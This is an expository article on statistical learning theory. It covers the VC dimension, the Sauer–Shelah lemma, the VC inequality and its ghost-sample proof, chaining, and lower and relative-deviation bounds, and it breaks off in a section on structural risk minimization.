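# Bounding estimation error with the VC inequality, the fat-shattering dimension and its dual

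## Estimation error, uniform convergence and the VC dimension

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from a limited number of examples will do on new ones. Its main tool is the uniform convergence bound, a guarantee that, for every rule in a collection at once, the average error on the examples is close to the long-run average error. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced the first general bound of this kind in 1968, for rules that answer yes or no. The bound depends on how many different patterns of answers the rules can produce, and the VC dimension, a whole number named after them, limits that count. Rules that output real numbers, such as prices or scores, need a finer measure, the fat-shattering dimension. The dual fat-shattering dimension is defined by swapping the roles of inputs and rules, and is used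 to construct some learning algorithms.

### The learning problem

Suppose someone wants to use a mango's color and softness to predict whether it will taste good, and has a record of earlier mangoes. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the theory with this example. An input x is a point in a square, with color along one side and softness along the other. A label y is 1 for a good mango and 0 for a bad one. The theory assumes that every example, past or future, is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution over pairs (x, y), which the learner does not know. The n recorded examples form the sample.

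A predictor is a function f from inputs to labels. Its loss on an example is 1 if it gets the label wrong and 0 otherwise. The risk R(f) is its average loss over the distribution, which here is the probability of mislabeling a new mango, and the empirical risk Rₙ(f) is its average loss on the sample. We can compute the empirical risk, but we want the risk itself to be low. Every bound in this section assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which is a strong assumption. For example, a market whose supplier changes in winter violates it.

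The learner also needs a restricted class of functions to choose from, since countless functions fit any given sample perfectly but differ on everything outside it. For mangoes, the class might be all rectangles in the square, where each rectangle classifies a mango as good if its color and softness both fall within certain limits. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses a predictor from the class with the lowest empirical risk.

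A problem is realizable if some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. The agnostic case drops that assumption. Predicting whether a mango tastes good from its color and softness is surely an agnostic problem, because two mangoes can match in both and still taste different, and no function of those two features is right about both mangoes.

The risk of the learned function h splits into two parts:

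R(h) = [R(h) − lowest risk in the class] + lowest risk in the class.

The bracket is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample. The remaining term is the approximation error, which comes from the choice of class. Some authors subtract the Bayes risk, the lowest risk any function could reach, from the approximation error, but this doesn't change the estimation error. In an example from the University of British Columbia's lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, the true relation is quadratic. Straight lines then have some approximation error but little estimation error, since a line is easy to fit. Polynomials of degree twenty have no approximation error beyond the Bayes risk, because they include the true curve, but they are flexible enough to fit noise in a small sample.

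Uniform convergence concerns only the estimation error. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that choosing a class with low approximation error remains informal and depends on what the learner knows about mangoes.

### Estimation error is at most twice the largest gap

Write g for the function in the class with the lowest risk, h for the function that ERM returns, and Δ for the largest gap |R(f) − Rₙ(f)| over all functions f in the class. Three inequalities link h to g:

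1. R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + Δ, because no gap in the class exceeds Δ.
2. Rₙ(h) ≤ Rₙ(g), because h has the lowest empirical risk in the class.
3. Rₙ(g) ≤ R(g) + Δ, again because no gap exceeds Δ.

Together they give R(h) − R(g) ≤ 2Δ, where the left side is the estimation error. (If no function in the class attains the lowest risk, the argument still works with a g whose risk is arbitrarily close to it.) This holds for any loss and any class, and it remains to show that Δ is small.

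A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size beyond which Δ ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution. The δ is unavoidable because an unrepresentative sample can mislead any method. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, stresses that this guarantee concerns the method's reliability before the sample is drawn. Once ERM has returned a particular h from a given sample, the theorem does not give the probability that this h is good.

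### From one function to a million

For a single function f, fixed in advance, the gap is an old problem. Its losses on the sample are n independent numbers between 0 and 1 whose expected value is R(f). Hoeffding's inequality, which Davenport and Romberg (2017) apply to empirical risk in their lecture notes, bounds how far the average of such numbers strays from its expected value:

P(|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

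Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) set the right side equal to δ and solve for ε, which gives a gap of at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.014. A predictor with a true error rate of 20% will therefore err on between 18.6% and 21.4% of the sample with probability at least 95%.

The words "fixed in advance" are important. If 1,024 people each guess the labels of ten mangoes by tossing a coin, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, and ERM will then pick someone who did.

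With infinitely many functions, ERM can fail completely. Let the inputs be drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, let every label be 1, and let the class contain every function that outputs 1 at finitely many points and 0 elsewhere. Each of these functions has risk 1, because a random input has probability zero of hitting one of its finitely many points. For the same reason, each has empirical risk 1 with probability 1, so the gap for any fixed function is zero and Hoeffding's inequality holds easily. But for every sample, the class also contains a function that memorizes it by outputting 1 at exactly the sample points. This function has empirical risk 0 and risk 1. Now add to the class the function that always outputs 1, which has risk 0. Both functions have empirical risk 0, so an ERM learner may return either. If it returns the memorizing function, the estimation error is 1,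 however large the sample.

For a finite class there is a simple repair. The union bound states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class has M functions, the probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more is therefore at most 2M exp(−2nε²), and with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 10,000 and 95% confidence as before, a class of a million functions raises the gap from 0.014 to about 0.030, so the estimation error of ERM is at most about 0.06. A trillion functions would raise the gap only to 0.040. The bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm, so it can stay small even for very large classes.

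Because this bound shrinks only as 1/√n, it takes about 350,000 examples to guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.01 over a million functions with 95% confidence. The number of examples needed for a given ε and δ is the sample complexity, and it is far lower in the realizable case. A function with risk above ε classifies n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). By the union bound, once n reaches ln(M/δ)/ε, the probability that any such function fits every example is at most δ. ERM returns a function that does fit every example, so its risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same million functions, accuracy and confidence, this takes about 1,700 examples. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives matching results for infinite classes, with the VC dimension in place of ln M. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the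 sample size grows with 1/ε in the realizable case and with 1/ε² in the agnostic case.

### Counting labelings in place of functions

Most classes of interest are infinite. For example, there is one threshold for every real number and one rectangle for every choice of four sides. The union bound gives no useful bound when M is infinite. But two functions that label all n points of a sample the same way have the same empirical risk on it, and even an infinite class produces at most 2ⁿ different labelings of those points, often far fewer.

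*On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) centers its theory on this count. Its growth function, here S(n), is the largest number of different labelings that the class produces on any n points, and it does not depend on the distribution. The paper's first example is the class of rays on a line, or thresholds. Each function labels a point 1 if it lies on one side of some cutoff. As the cutoff slides past n points one at a time, the labeling changes n times, so S(n) = n + 1. For ten points, thresholds produce 11 of the 1,024 possible labelings.

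An interval on the line assigns the label 1 to the points inside it, which are always consecutive. There are n(n + 1)/2 nonempty sets of consecutive points among n points, and including the empty set gives S(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1.

When an axis-aligned rectangle in the plane labels n points, the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the points labeled 1 determine the labeling, because the smallest axis-aligned rectangle around them contains exactly the points labeled 1. These are at most four points, so the number of labelings is at most the number of ways to choose four or fewer points out of n. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n, then S(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + C(n, 3) + C(n, 4).

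Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the labelings produced by half-spaces of the form w·x ≥ 1, where w is a vector of weights. Each sample point x cuts the space of all possible w in two, separating the vectors that label x with 1 from those that label it with 0. After n cuts, two vectors in the same cell label every point alike, so the number of labelings is the number of cells. A new cut adds one cell for each piece into which the earlier cuts divide it. The largest number of cells that n cuts can make in k dimensions, Φ(k, n), therefore satisfies Φ(k, n) = Φ(k, n − 1) + Φ(k − 1, n − 1). In the plane, this gives 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2. The form w·x ≥ 1 leaves out every half-space that contains the origin. Allowing any offset includes all half-planes, and the same method then gives n² − n + 2.

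In each of these cases, the maximum number of labelings the class can produce on n points equals 2ⁿ for small n and is less than 2ⁿ for larger n. Thresholds produce both labelings of one point but only three of the four labelings of two points. A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labeling of them, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite.

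### How to find a VC dimension

The standard procedure is to prove a lower bound and an upper bound on the VC dimension, and Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar's textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* does this for a series of classes. To show that the dimension is at least d, it is enough to find one set of d points that the class shatters. For example, half-planes shatter any three points that form a triangle, so their VC dimension is at least 3. This holds even though they cannot shatter three points on a line, since no half-plane contains the outer two without the middle one.

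To prove the upper bound, one shows that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points, wherever they lie. This also rules out larger sets, because a class that shatters a set shatters all of its subsets. The upper bound is usually harder to prove than the lower bound. Sometimes one impossible labeling is enough. For example, an interval cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one, so intervals have d = 2. Other proofs count labelings. Rectangles shatter four points in a diamond, because a rectangle can contain any subset of the four corners and exclude the rest, so d ≥ 4. On five points the count above allows at most 31 labelings, fewer than the 32 needed for shattering, so d = 4. Counting also bounds the VC dimension of every finite class. Shattering d points takes 2ᵈ different functions, so a class of M functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ M, which gives a limit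 of 19 for a million functions.

In k dimensions, half-spaces have VC dimension k + 1. For the lower bound, take the origin and the k standard basis vectors, and give them any labels y₀, y₁, …, yₖ in {+1, −1}. The function w·x + y₀/2, with w = (y₁, …, yₖ), equals y₀/2 at the origin and yᵢ + y₀/2 at the i-th basis vector, so its sign matches the label at every point.

The upper bound uses Radon's theorem, which guarantees that any k + 2 points in k dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. Finding coefficients that sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the points zero means solving k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns, so there is a solution in which the coefficients are not all zero. The points with positive coefficients form one group and the rest form the other. After rescaling, a weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second.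 A half-space that contained the first group and missed the second would have to both contain and miss this common point, so that labeling is impossible and half-spaces cannot shatter any set of k + 2 points. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, proves the version for half-spaces through the origin by a similar argument, with extra care for points exactly on the boundary, a case that a well-known textbook proof skips.

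In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters: one cutoff for a threshold, two endpoints for an interval, four sides for a rectangle, k weights and an offset for a half-space. For other classes, the parameter count is only a useful first guess. Rectangles that can rotate have five parameters and VC dimension 7. Convex polygons with k corners have VC dimension 2k + 1. If the number of corners is unlimited, the dimension is infinite, because any subset of points on a circle forms the corners of a convex polygon that excludes the other points.

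The sine class has infinite VC dimension even though it has only one parameter, ω. It labels a number x with 1 if sin(ωx) > 0 and with 0 otherwise. For any labeling of the points 0.1, 0.01, ..., 10⁻ⁿ, a suitable ω is π plus 10ⁱπ for each point 10⁻ⁱ that should get the label 0. At the point 10⁻ʲ, each term added for a smaller point contributes an even multiple of π, which doesn't change the sine. The term for the point itself, if there is one, contributes exactly π and flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to a positive number less than π/9, which is too small to change the sign. For instance, ω = 101π labels 0.1 and 0.001 with 1 and 0.01 with 0, because the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive. Since the construction works for every n, the class shatters sets of every size.

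The trick depends on unlimited precision in ω. On a machine that stores ω in 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² members, so its VC dimension is at most 32. Sterkenburg discusses the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's objection that a measure by which a one-parameter family is infinitely complex cannot be a measure of simplicity. The reply is that a class able to fit every configuration of labels is complex in the sense that matters for learning, and that the parameter count depends on how the functions are written, while the VC dimension does not. The second point seems hard to dispute, since writing a threshold as a + b gives it two parameters without changing the class of functions.

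| Class | Most labelings of n points | For n = 10, out of 1,024 | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | n + 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Intervals | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 56 | 2 |
| Half-planes | n² − n + 2 | 92 | 3 |
| Axis-aligned rectangles | at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, 4) | at most 386 | 4 |
| Sine class | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | infinite |

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Every class in the table with a finite VC dimension has a growth function no larger than a polynomial in n, and the degree of that polynomial is at most d. The Sauer–Shelah lemma makes this a general fact. If a class has VC dimension d, then for every n

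S(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

If a class misses at least one labeling of every set of d + 1 points, it must miss nearly all labelings of any n points once n is large.

Sutherland gives a short proof using a stronger result due to Alain Pajor: on any finite set of points, a class produces at most as many labelings as it shatters subsets, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction on the number of labelings. If there is only one, the bound holds because the empty set is shattered. If there are more, some point x receives both labels, and the class splits into the functions that label x with 1 and those that label it with 0. The two parts have no labeling in common, so their numbers of labelings add up to the total. Each part has fewer labelings than the whole class, so by induction it shatters at least as many subsets as it has labelings.

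It remains to check that the whole class shatters at least as many subsets as its two halves do in total. The whole class shatters every subset that either half shatters, but the total counts a subset T twice if both halves shatter it. In that case the whole class also shatters T together with x, because one half supplies the labelings with x = 1 and the other those with x = 0. Neither half shatters this larger set alone, because x has the same label throughout each half. So for each subset that the total counts twice, the whole class shatters a different larger subset that the total does not count. This proves Pajor's statement. The lemma follows because a class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, and n points have C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) subsets of that size or smaller. The bound can be exact. For example, intervals on three points produce 7 labelings and shatter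 the 7 subsets with at most two points.

Chang and Fang (2025), in *VC-Dimension vs Degree*, found a different short proof using linear algebra. They treat each labeling of n points as a corner of an n-dimensional cube and consider polynomials on the corners in which no variable appears squared. If such a polynomial is not zero everywhere, it has a term of highest degree. Fixing the variables outside that term at any values does not remove the term, because only a term of higher degree could cancel it. The polynomial is therefore still nonzero somewhere, so the corners where it is nonzero shatter all the variables outside the term.

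Let A be the set of labelings that a class with VC dimension d produces on n points, where d < n. If a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − d − 1 vanished everywhere outside A, then A would shatter at least d + 1 points, which is impossible. The values outside A therefore determine every polynomial of degree at most n − d − 1. The space of these polynomials has dimension C(n, 0) + … + C(n, n − d − 1), so at least that many corners lie outside A. Subtracting this number from 2ⁿ gives the lemma's upper bound on the size of A.

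*In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) reports that Vapnik and Chervonenkis stated a version of the lemma without proof in their 1968 announcement, probably because the note was only three pages long. They published a proof in 1971, and Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published one in 1972. Sauer told Bottou that the question had come from Paul Erdős. He also relayed a story that Shelah had asked Micha Perles for a proof, that both then forgot about it, and that Shelah later asked Perles to prove it again. Sauer's bound is the best possible, while the 1971 bound is a polynomial one degree higher. If m is the first sample size at which the class fails to produce all 2ᵐ labelings, Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound the growth function by nᵐ + 1. For thresholds m is 2, so their bound is n² + 1, whereas the lemma gives the exact value, n + 1.

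For calculations a rougher form is handier. When n ≥ d,

S(n) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ,

with e ≈ 2.718. To get it, multiply each term C(n, i) in the sum by (n/d)ᵈ⁻ⁱ, which is at least 1, and let the sum run on to i = n. By the binomial theorem the result equals (n/d)ᵈ(1 + d/n)ⁿ, and (1 + d/n)ⁿ is at most eᵈ. For half-planes and 10,000 points the formula gives about 7 × 10¹¹. The true maximum is about 10⁸, so the formula overshoots by a factor of several thousand, but a union bound uses only the logarithm, which is 27 instead of 18. The logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, for comparison, is about 6,900.

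A growth function is therefore either 2ⁿ for every n or at most polynomial, and the second case holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg states the consequence as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning: a binary class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM learns it in exactly those cases. The proof that finite dimension suffices cannot simply replace M with S(n) in the union bound, because Hoeffding's inequality covers only functions fixed before the data are drawn, and the functions that represent the different labelings depend on which points the sample contains. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by introducing a second sample that the learner never has to draw.

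## Bounding the error of a binary class with the VC inequality

The second sample leads to a bound with the same shape as the one for finite classes, but with the growth function in place of the number of functions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that for every binary class, every distribution and every ε with nε² ≥ 2,

P(Δ > ε) ≤ 4 S(2n) exp(−nε²/8),

where Δ is again the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class. The condition nε² ≥ 2 costs nothing. When it fails, the right side is more than 3, and no probability exceeds 1. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

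Δ ≤ √(8 (ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

If the VC dimension d is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma gives ln S(2n) ≤ d ln(2en/d). This bound grows only logarithmically in n, so the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. If d is infinite, S(2n) is 4ⁿ, which grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks, so the inequality gives no useful bound at any sample size. For thresholds, S(2n) is 2n + 1, and the inequality implies Valery Glivenko's 1933 theorem that the fraction of sample points below a cutoff approaches the true probability for all cutoffs at once.

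### Why one sample is not enough

S(n) cannot simply replace M in the union bound, which would then give 2 S(n) exp(−2nε²), much smaller than the bound above. *A Refinement of Vapnik–Chervonenkis' Theorem* (Iosevich, Vagharshakyan and Wyman, 2026) states the classical theorem in the form above and argues for it in the same way before refining it.

The memorizing functions from the previous section show that the formula is false. For every sample, one of them has empirical risk 0 and risk 1, so Δ is always 1. Their growth function is 2ⁿ. For n = 10 and ε = 0.9, the formula gives a bound of 2 × 1,024 × exp(−16.2), or about 0.0002, on the probability that Δ exceeds 0.9, but that probability is 1.

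### The proof

The proof begins by comparing the sample with a ghost sample of n further independent examples. The ghost sample is used only in the proof. We write R′ₙ(f) for the average loss of f on it.

Suppose that some function has a gap of more than ε on the first sample, and choose one such function f by looking at the first sample alone. The ghost sample is independent of that choice, so as far as the ghost sample is concerned, f is fixed in advance. The variance of R′ₙ(f) is at most 1/(4n). Chebyshev's inequality, by which an average strays further than t from its expected value with probability at most its variance divided by t², then shows that R′ₙ(f) is more than ε/2 away from R(f) with probability at most 1/(nε²). This is at most 1/2, since nε² ≥ 2. So with probability at least 1/2 the ghost average lies within ε/2 of the risk while the first average is more than ε away from it,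 and the two averages differ by more than ε/2. Therefore

P(Δ > ε) ≤ 2 P(some f in the class has |Rₙ(f) − R′ₙ(f)| > ε/2).

The unknown risk has dropped out, and the right side depends only on errors at 2n points.

Next, we pair the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other. For each pair, we toss a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands heads. All 2n examples come independently from one distribution, so the swaps do not change the probability of any event. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead averaged over all reorderings of the 2n examples, and left out the "simple but long computation" that this requires. With swaps, we can use Hoeffding's inequality in place of that computation.

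Once the 2n examples are fixed, only the coins are random. The class produces at most S(2n) labelings of these points, and two functions with the same labeling make the same errors, so it is enough to consider one function per labeling. The choice is valid this time because it depends on the points and not on the coins.

For one such function, a pair contributes nothing to the difference between the averages if the function is right on both members or wrong on both. Otherwise it contributes 1/n or −1/n with equal probability. Hoeffding's inequality for n independent numbers between −1 and 1 bounds the probability that their average exceeds ε/2 in absolute value by 2 exp(−nε²/8). The union bound multiplies this by S(2n). The result holds for any 2n points, so it also holds when the points are random. Multiplying by the factor 2 from the ghost sample gives the stated inequality.

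S(2n) is only an upper bound on the number of labelings of the points actually drawn, and a particular distribution may allow far fewer. If the input is the roll of a die, even the class of all functions that output 1 at finitely many points produces at most 64 labelings, and its gaps shrink to zero although its VC dimension is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the gaps shrink to zero under a given distribution exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labelings of the sample, divided by n, goes to zero. A learner usually does not know the distribution, so most applications use the VC dimension.

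### What the inequality gives for ten dimensions

Half-spaces in nine dimensions have VC dimension 10. With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ln S(2n) is at most 10 ln(54,366), or about 109, and ln(4/δ) is about 4.4. The gap is therefore at most √(8 × 113.4 / 100,000), or about 0.095. The estimation error of ERM is at most twice that, so the guarantee allows ERM's predictor to have an error rate up to about 19 percentage points higher than that of the best half-space.

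Higher confidence raises the bound on the gap only slightly, from 0.095 to 0.100 when δ drops from 0.05 to one in a million. Higher accuracy takes many more examples. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 13 million, whereas the simple ratio d/ε² is 100,000.

The factor of 130 between these numbers is the product of the constant 8 and an average of 16.2 per dimension, which comes mostly from the logarithm. Hoeffding's inequality for a single function has 1/2 in place of the 8, which is 16 times smaller. The proof loses a factor of 4 by replacing ε with ε/2, and another factor of 4 because a difference of two losses ranges from −1 to 1 while a single loss ranges from 0 to 1. At 13 million examples, ln(2en/d) contributes 15.8 for each of the ten dimensions, and the confidence term raises the average to 16.2.

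The constants differ between textbooks because the proofs differ in detail. Nowak (2009), in *The Proof of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) Inequality*, treats the two samples separately after introducing the random signs. This replaces S(2n) with S(n), but each sample now only has to deviate by ε/4, so the exponent becomes four times smaller. Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, recovered Hoeffding's exponent of 2nε² by using a much longer ghost sample, which replaces S(2n) with S(n²). The average over this longer sample is very close to the true risk, so almost none of ε is lost. *My first VC bound* gives a one-sided version that only limits how far the risk can exceed the empirical risk, with 2/δ in place of the two-sided bound's 4/δ.

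*A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (Portier, 2026) gives a recent improvement. It bounds gaps in proportion to the square root of the risk or of the empirical risk. Neither root exceeds 1, so its two inequalities together also bound the ordinary gap, with nε²/4 in the exponent.

| Version | Bound on P(Δ > ε) | Gap for d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowak | 8 S(n) exp(−nε²/32) | 0.185 |
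| Vapnik and Chervonenkis | 4 S(2n) exp(−nε²/8) | 0.095 |
| Implied by Portier | 2.5 S(2n) exp(−nε²/4) | 0.067 |
| Devroye | c S(n²) exp(−2nε²) | 0.034, if c is 10,000 |

The error bound depends heavily on the exponent in the VC inequality and very little on the factor in front, which enters through its logarithm. The most common version of the inequality can give a bound almost three times as large as necessary here, so a tighter version is better for calculating a numerical bound.

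### Removing the logarithm

All of these versions need a sample size of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². The factor log(1/ε) comes from the union bound, which adds up the probabilities for all labelings as if the labelings were unrelated. Many of them differ at only a few points, so their gaps are similar.

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, credit the removal of the logarithm to three works. In 1978 Richard Dudley applied chaining, a method that approximates each function at successively finer distances, to sample averages. In 1994 Michel Talagrand sharpened the bounds on the deviations of these averages. In 1995 David Haussler showed that (C/r)ᵈ representatives, for some constant C, are enough to come within a fraction r of every labeling, however many points there are. Dudley's earlier count had an extra factor of log(1/r) inside the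 parentheses.

A rough calculation shows why this works. We approximate each labeling first to within half of the points, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The correction at step k changes about a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the labels, so its typical effect on the gap is about √(2⁻ᵏ/n). The logarithm of the number of possible corrections is of order dk, which multiplies the effect by about √(dk). Step k therefore contributes an amount proportional to √(d/n) · √(k/2ᵏ). Because the corrections shrink faster than the logarithms grow, the sum of √(k/2ᵏ) over all k is finite, about 4, and the total is a constant times √(d/n).

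The resulting sample size, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², is enough for uniform convergence and therefore for ERM. As *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts, this makes ERM optimal in the agnostic setting up to a constant factor.

Removing the logarithm introduces a large constant factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) tracks the constants through a chaining proof and finds that ERM has estimation error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once n reaches 2¹⁶(d + log(2/δ))/ε². For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and an estimation error of 0.02, this requires 2.2 billion examples, while the 1971 inequality requires 13 million for the same guarantee. The bound without the logarithm is better only when n exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰.

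Other proofs have smaller constants. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses a chaining estimate with constant 60, which by symmetrization implies that the expected value of the largest excess of risk over empirical risk is at most 60√(d/n). In the example this bound is 0.6, still far above 0.095. None of these authors tried to make the constants small, so the true ones may be much lower. But so far chaining has established how the sample size grows and has not improved the numbers one would calculate for a real class.

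### No learner can beat √(d/n)

The matching lower bound holds for every possible learner. Take d points that the class shatters and give each probability 1/d. At each point, toss a coin to decide whether the label 1 has probability (1 + β)/2 or (1 − β)/2, for some small β. The best predictor chooses the more likely label at each point, and it belongs to the class because the class shatters the points.

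The learner sees about n/d labels at each point and can do no better than to follow the majority. Let β = z√(d/n). By the normal approximation, the majority is then wrong with probability 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A wrong choice at one point adds β/d to the risk. Summing over the d points gives an expected estimation error of about

z (1 − Φ(z)) √(d/n).

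A larger z makes each mistake add more error but makes mistakes less likely. The product of the error added per mistake and the probability of a mistake is largest at z ≈ 0.75, where it is about 0.17√(d/n).

In *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016) proved that 0.17 is the exact constant in the limit of large n/d. In that limit, for every class of VC dimension d and every learner, some distribution makes the expected estimation error at least as large as the bound with this constant, and ERM never exceeds that bound on the class of all labelings of d points. The best earlier bound implied a constant of only 0.0009. The confidence term is also unavoidable, because determining which way a coin is biased takes a number of tosses proportional to log(1/δ)/ε².

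In the example, each of the ten points appears about 10,000 times, and the likelier label has probability 0.504. The majority label in the sample is wrong at a given point about 23% of the time, so the expected estimation error is 0.0017, compared with the upper bound of 0.19. The theory therefore establishes how the error depends on d and n, but the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about 100 for a class with d = 10. The lower bound requires only about 720 examples for an expected estimation error of 0.02.

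### The realizable case

When some function in the class fits the labels perfectly, ERM returns a function with no errors on the sample. To bound its risk, we only need to rule out functions that have high risk but make no errors on the sample. The ghost sample gives a short proof.

Suppose a function with risk above ε makes no errors on the first sample. Once nε is at least 8, it makes at least nε/2 errors on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2, again by Chebyshev's inequality. Now swap the pairs at random. If the function makes k errors on the 2n points, all k must land in the ghost sample, and the probability of this is at most 2⁻ᵏ. The union bound over labelings then gives

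P(some f has Rₙ(f) = 0 and R(f) > ε) ≤ 2 S(2n) 2^(−nε/2).

The exponent now contains ε instead of ε². Solving for ε gives a risk bound of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0033. Portier removes the factors of 2 in front and in the exponent, which halves the bound to 0.0016. With that version, guaranteeing a risk of at most 0.02 takes about 6,100 examples, compared with 13 million in the agnostic case.

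The lower bound again uses shattered points. The distribution gives d − 1 of them probability 1/n each and puts the rest on one further point. Each rare point is missing from the sample with probability about 1/e, and the learner can then only guess its label. The expected risk is therefore about (d − 1)/(2en). Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, attribute this bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to Haussler and colleagues. In the example, the bound is 0.000017.

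In the realizable case, chaining cannot remove the logarithm, because some ERM learners need it. Let the inputs be 1,000 equally likely points, let every label be 0, and let the class contain the functions that output 1 at no more than ten points. This class has VC dimension d = 10. After 4,600 random examples, about ten points have not appeared. An ERM learner may return the function that outputs 1 at exactly those ten, which fits the sample and has risk ε = 0.01. The sample size of 4,600 is d/ε = 1,000 multiplied by ln(1/ε) ≈ 4.6. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) notes that ERM attains the optimal order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, while attaining the optimal order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case requires a different learner, the first of which Steve Hanneke constructed in 2016.

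### Between the two cases

Few practical problems are realizable, but in many the best function in the class has a low risk. The ordinary VC inequality does not use this fact. Consider 1,000 pairs of examples and a function that errs on exactly one member of 100 of them and on neither member of the rest. For the two averages to differ by more than 0.05 after the swaps, more than 75 of the 100 relevant coins must fall the same way, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The proof above bounds this probability by only 0.57, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality as if all 1,000 pairs could contribute to the difference.

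Relative-deviation bounds make use of the difference by dividing the gap by √R(f). Panchenko (2001), in *Some extensions of an inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis*, gives the classical version: with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ 2 √(R(f) (ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

If the empirical risk is zero, we can divide both sides by √R(f) to get a risk of order 1/n, up to the logarithm. If the risk is near 1/2, the gap is of order 1/√n as before. Between these cases, the bound changes smoothly from one rate to the other.

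This form has the unknown risk on both sides. Portier solves for it and improves the 4 to 3/2. Writing A for ln(1.5 S(2n)/δ), the result is

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2 √(Rₙ(f) A/n) + 4A/n,

and everything on the right can be computed from the sample and the growth function. In the running example, a predictor with 1% errors on the sample has a risk of at most 2.1%. With 20% errors on the sample the limit is 23.4%, whereas the ordinary VC inequality gives 29.5%. Going from 4 to 3/2 changes these numbers by less than one percent of their size. A more substantial novelty in Portier's paper is the inequality in the opposite direction, which limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the risk in proportion to √Rₙ(f). Earlier versions of it needed an extra term in the denominator.

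ERM therefore has an estimation error of order √(L d ln(n/d)/n) + d ln(n/d)/n, where L is the lowest risk in the class. Devroye and Lugosi showed that no learner can do better than order √(L(d − 1)/n), so some such dependence on L is unavoidable. They reused the construction with biased coins but gave the shattered points less total probability, so that the best function in the class had risk exactly L. Mathiasen and colleagues report that sharper analysis reduces the logarithm in ERM's first term to ln(1/L), which matters only when L is close to zero, but leaves the logarithm in the second term. They remove both logarithms with a learner other than ERM.

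### Choosing among nested classes

So far the class was given, but in practice someone has to choose it. A richer class lowers the approximation error but raises the bound on the estimation error. Structural risk minimization (SRM) uses the bound to make this choice. It starts from a sequence of classes, each usually containing the one before, and looks for the function that minimizes the sum of the empirical risk and a penalty for the complexity of its class.

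The gap bound has to hold for all classes at once, so Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, divides the permitted failure probability δ among them. Class k gets wₖδ, where the weights wₖ add up to at most 1. A typical choice is wₖ = 6/(π²k²). By the union bound, the probability that the gap bound fails for at least one class is at most δ. The penalty for class k is the usual gap bound with wₖδ in place of δ.

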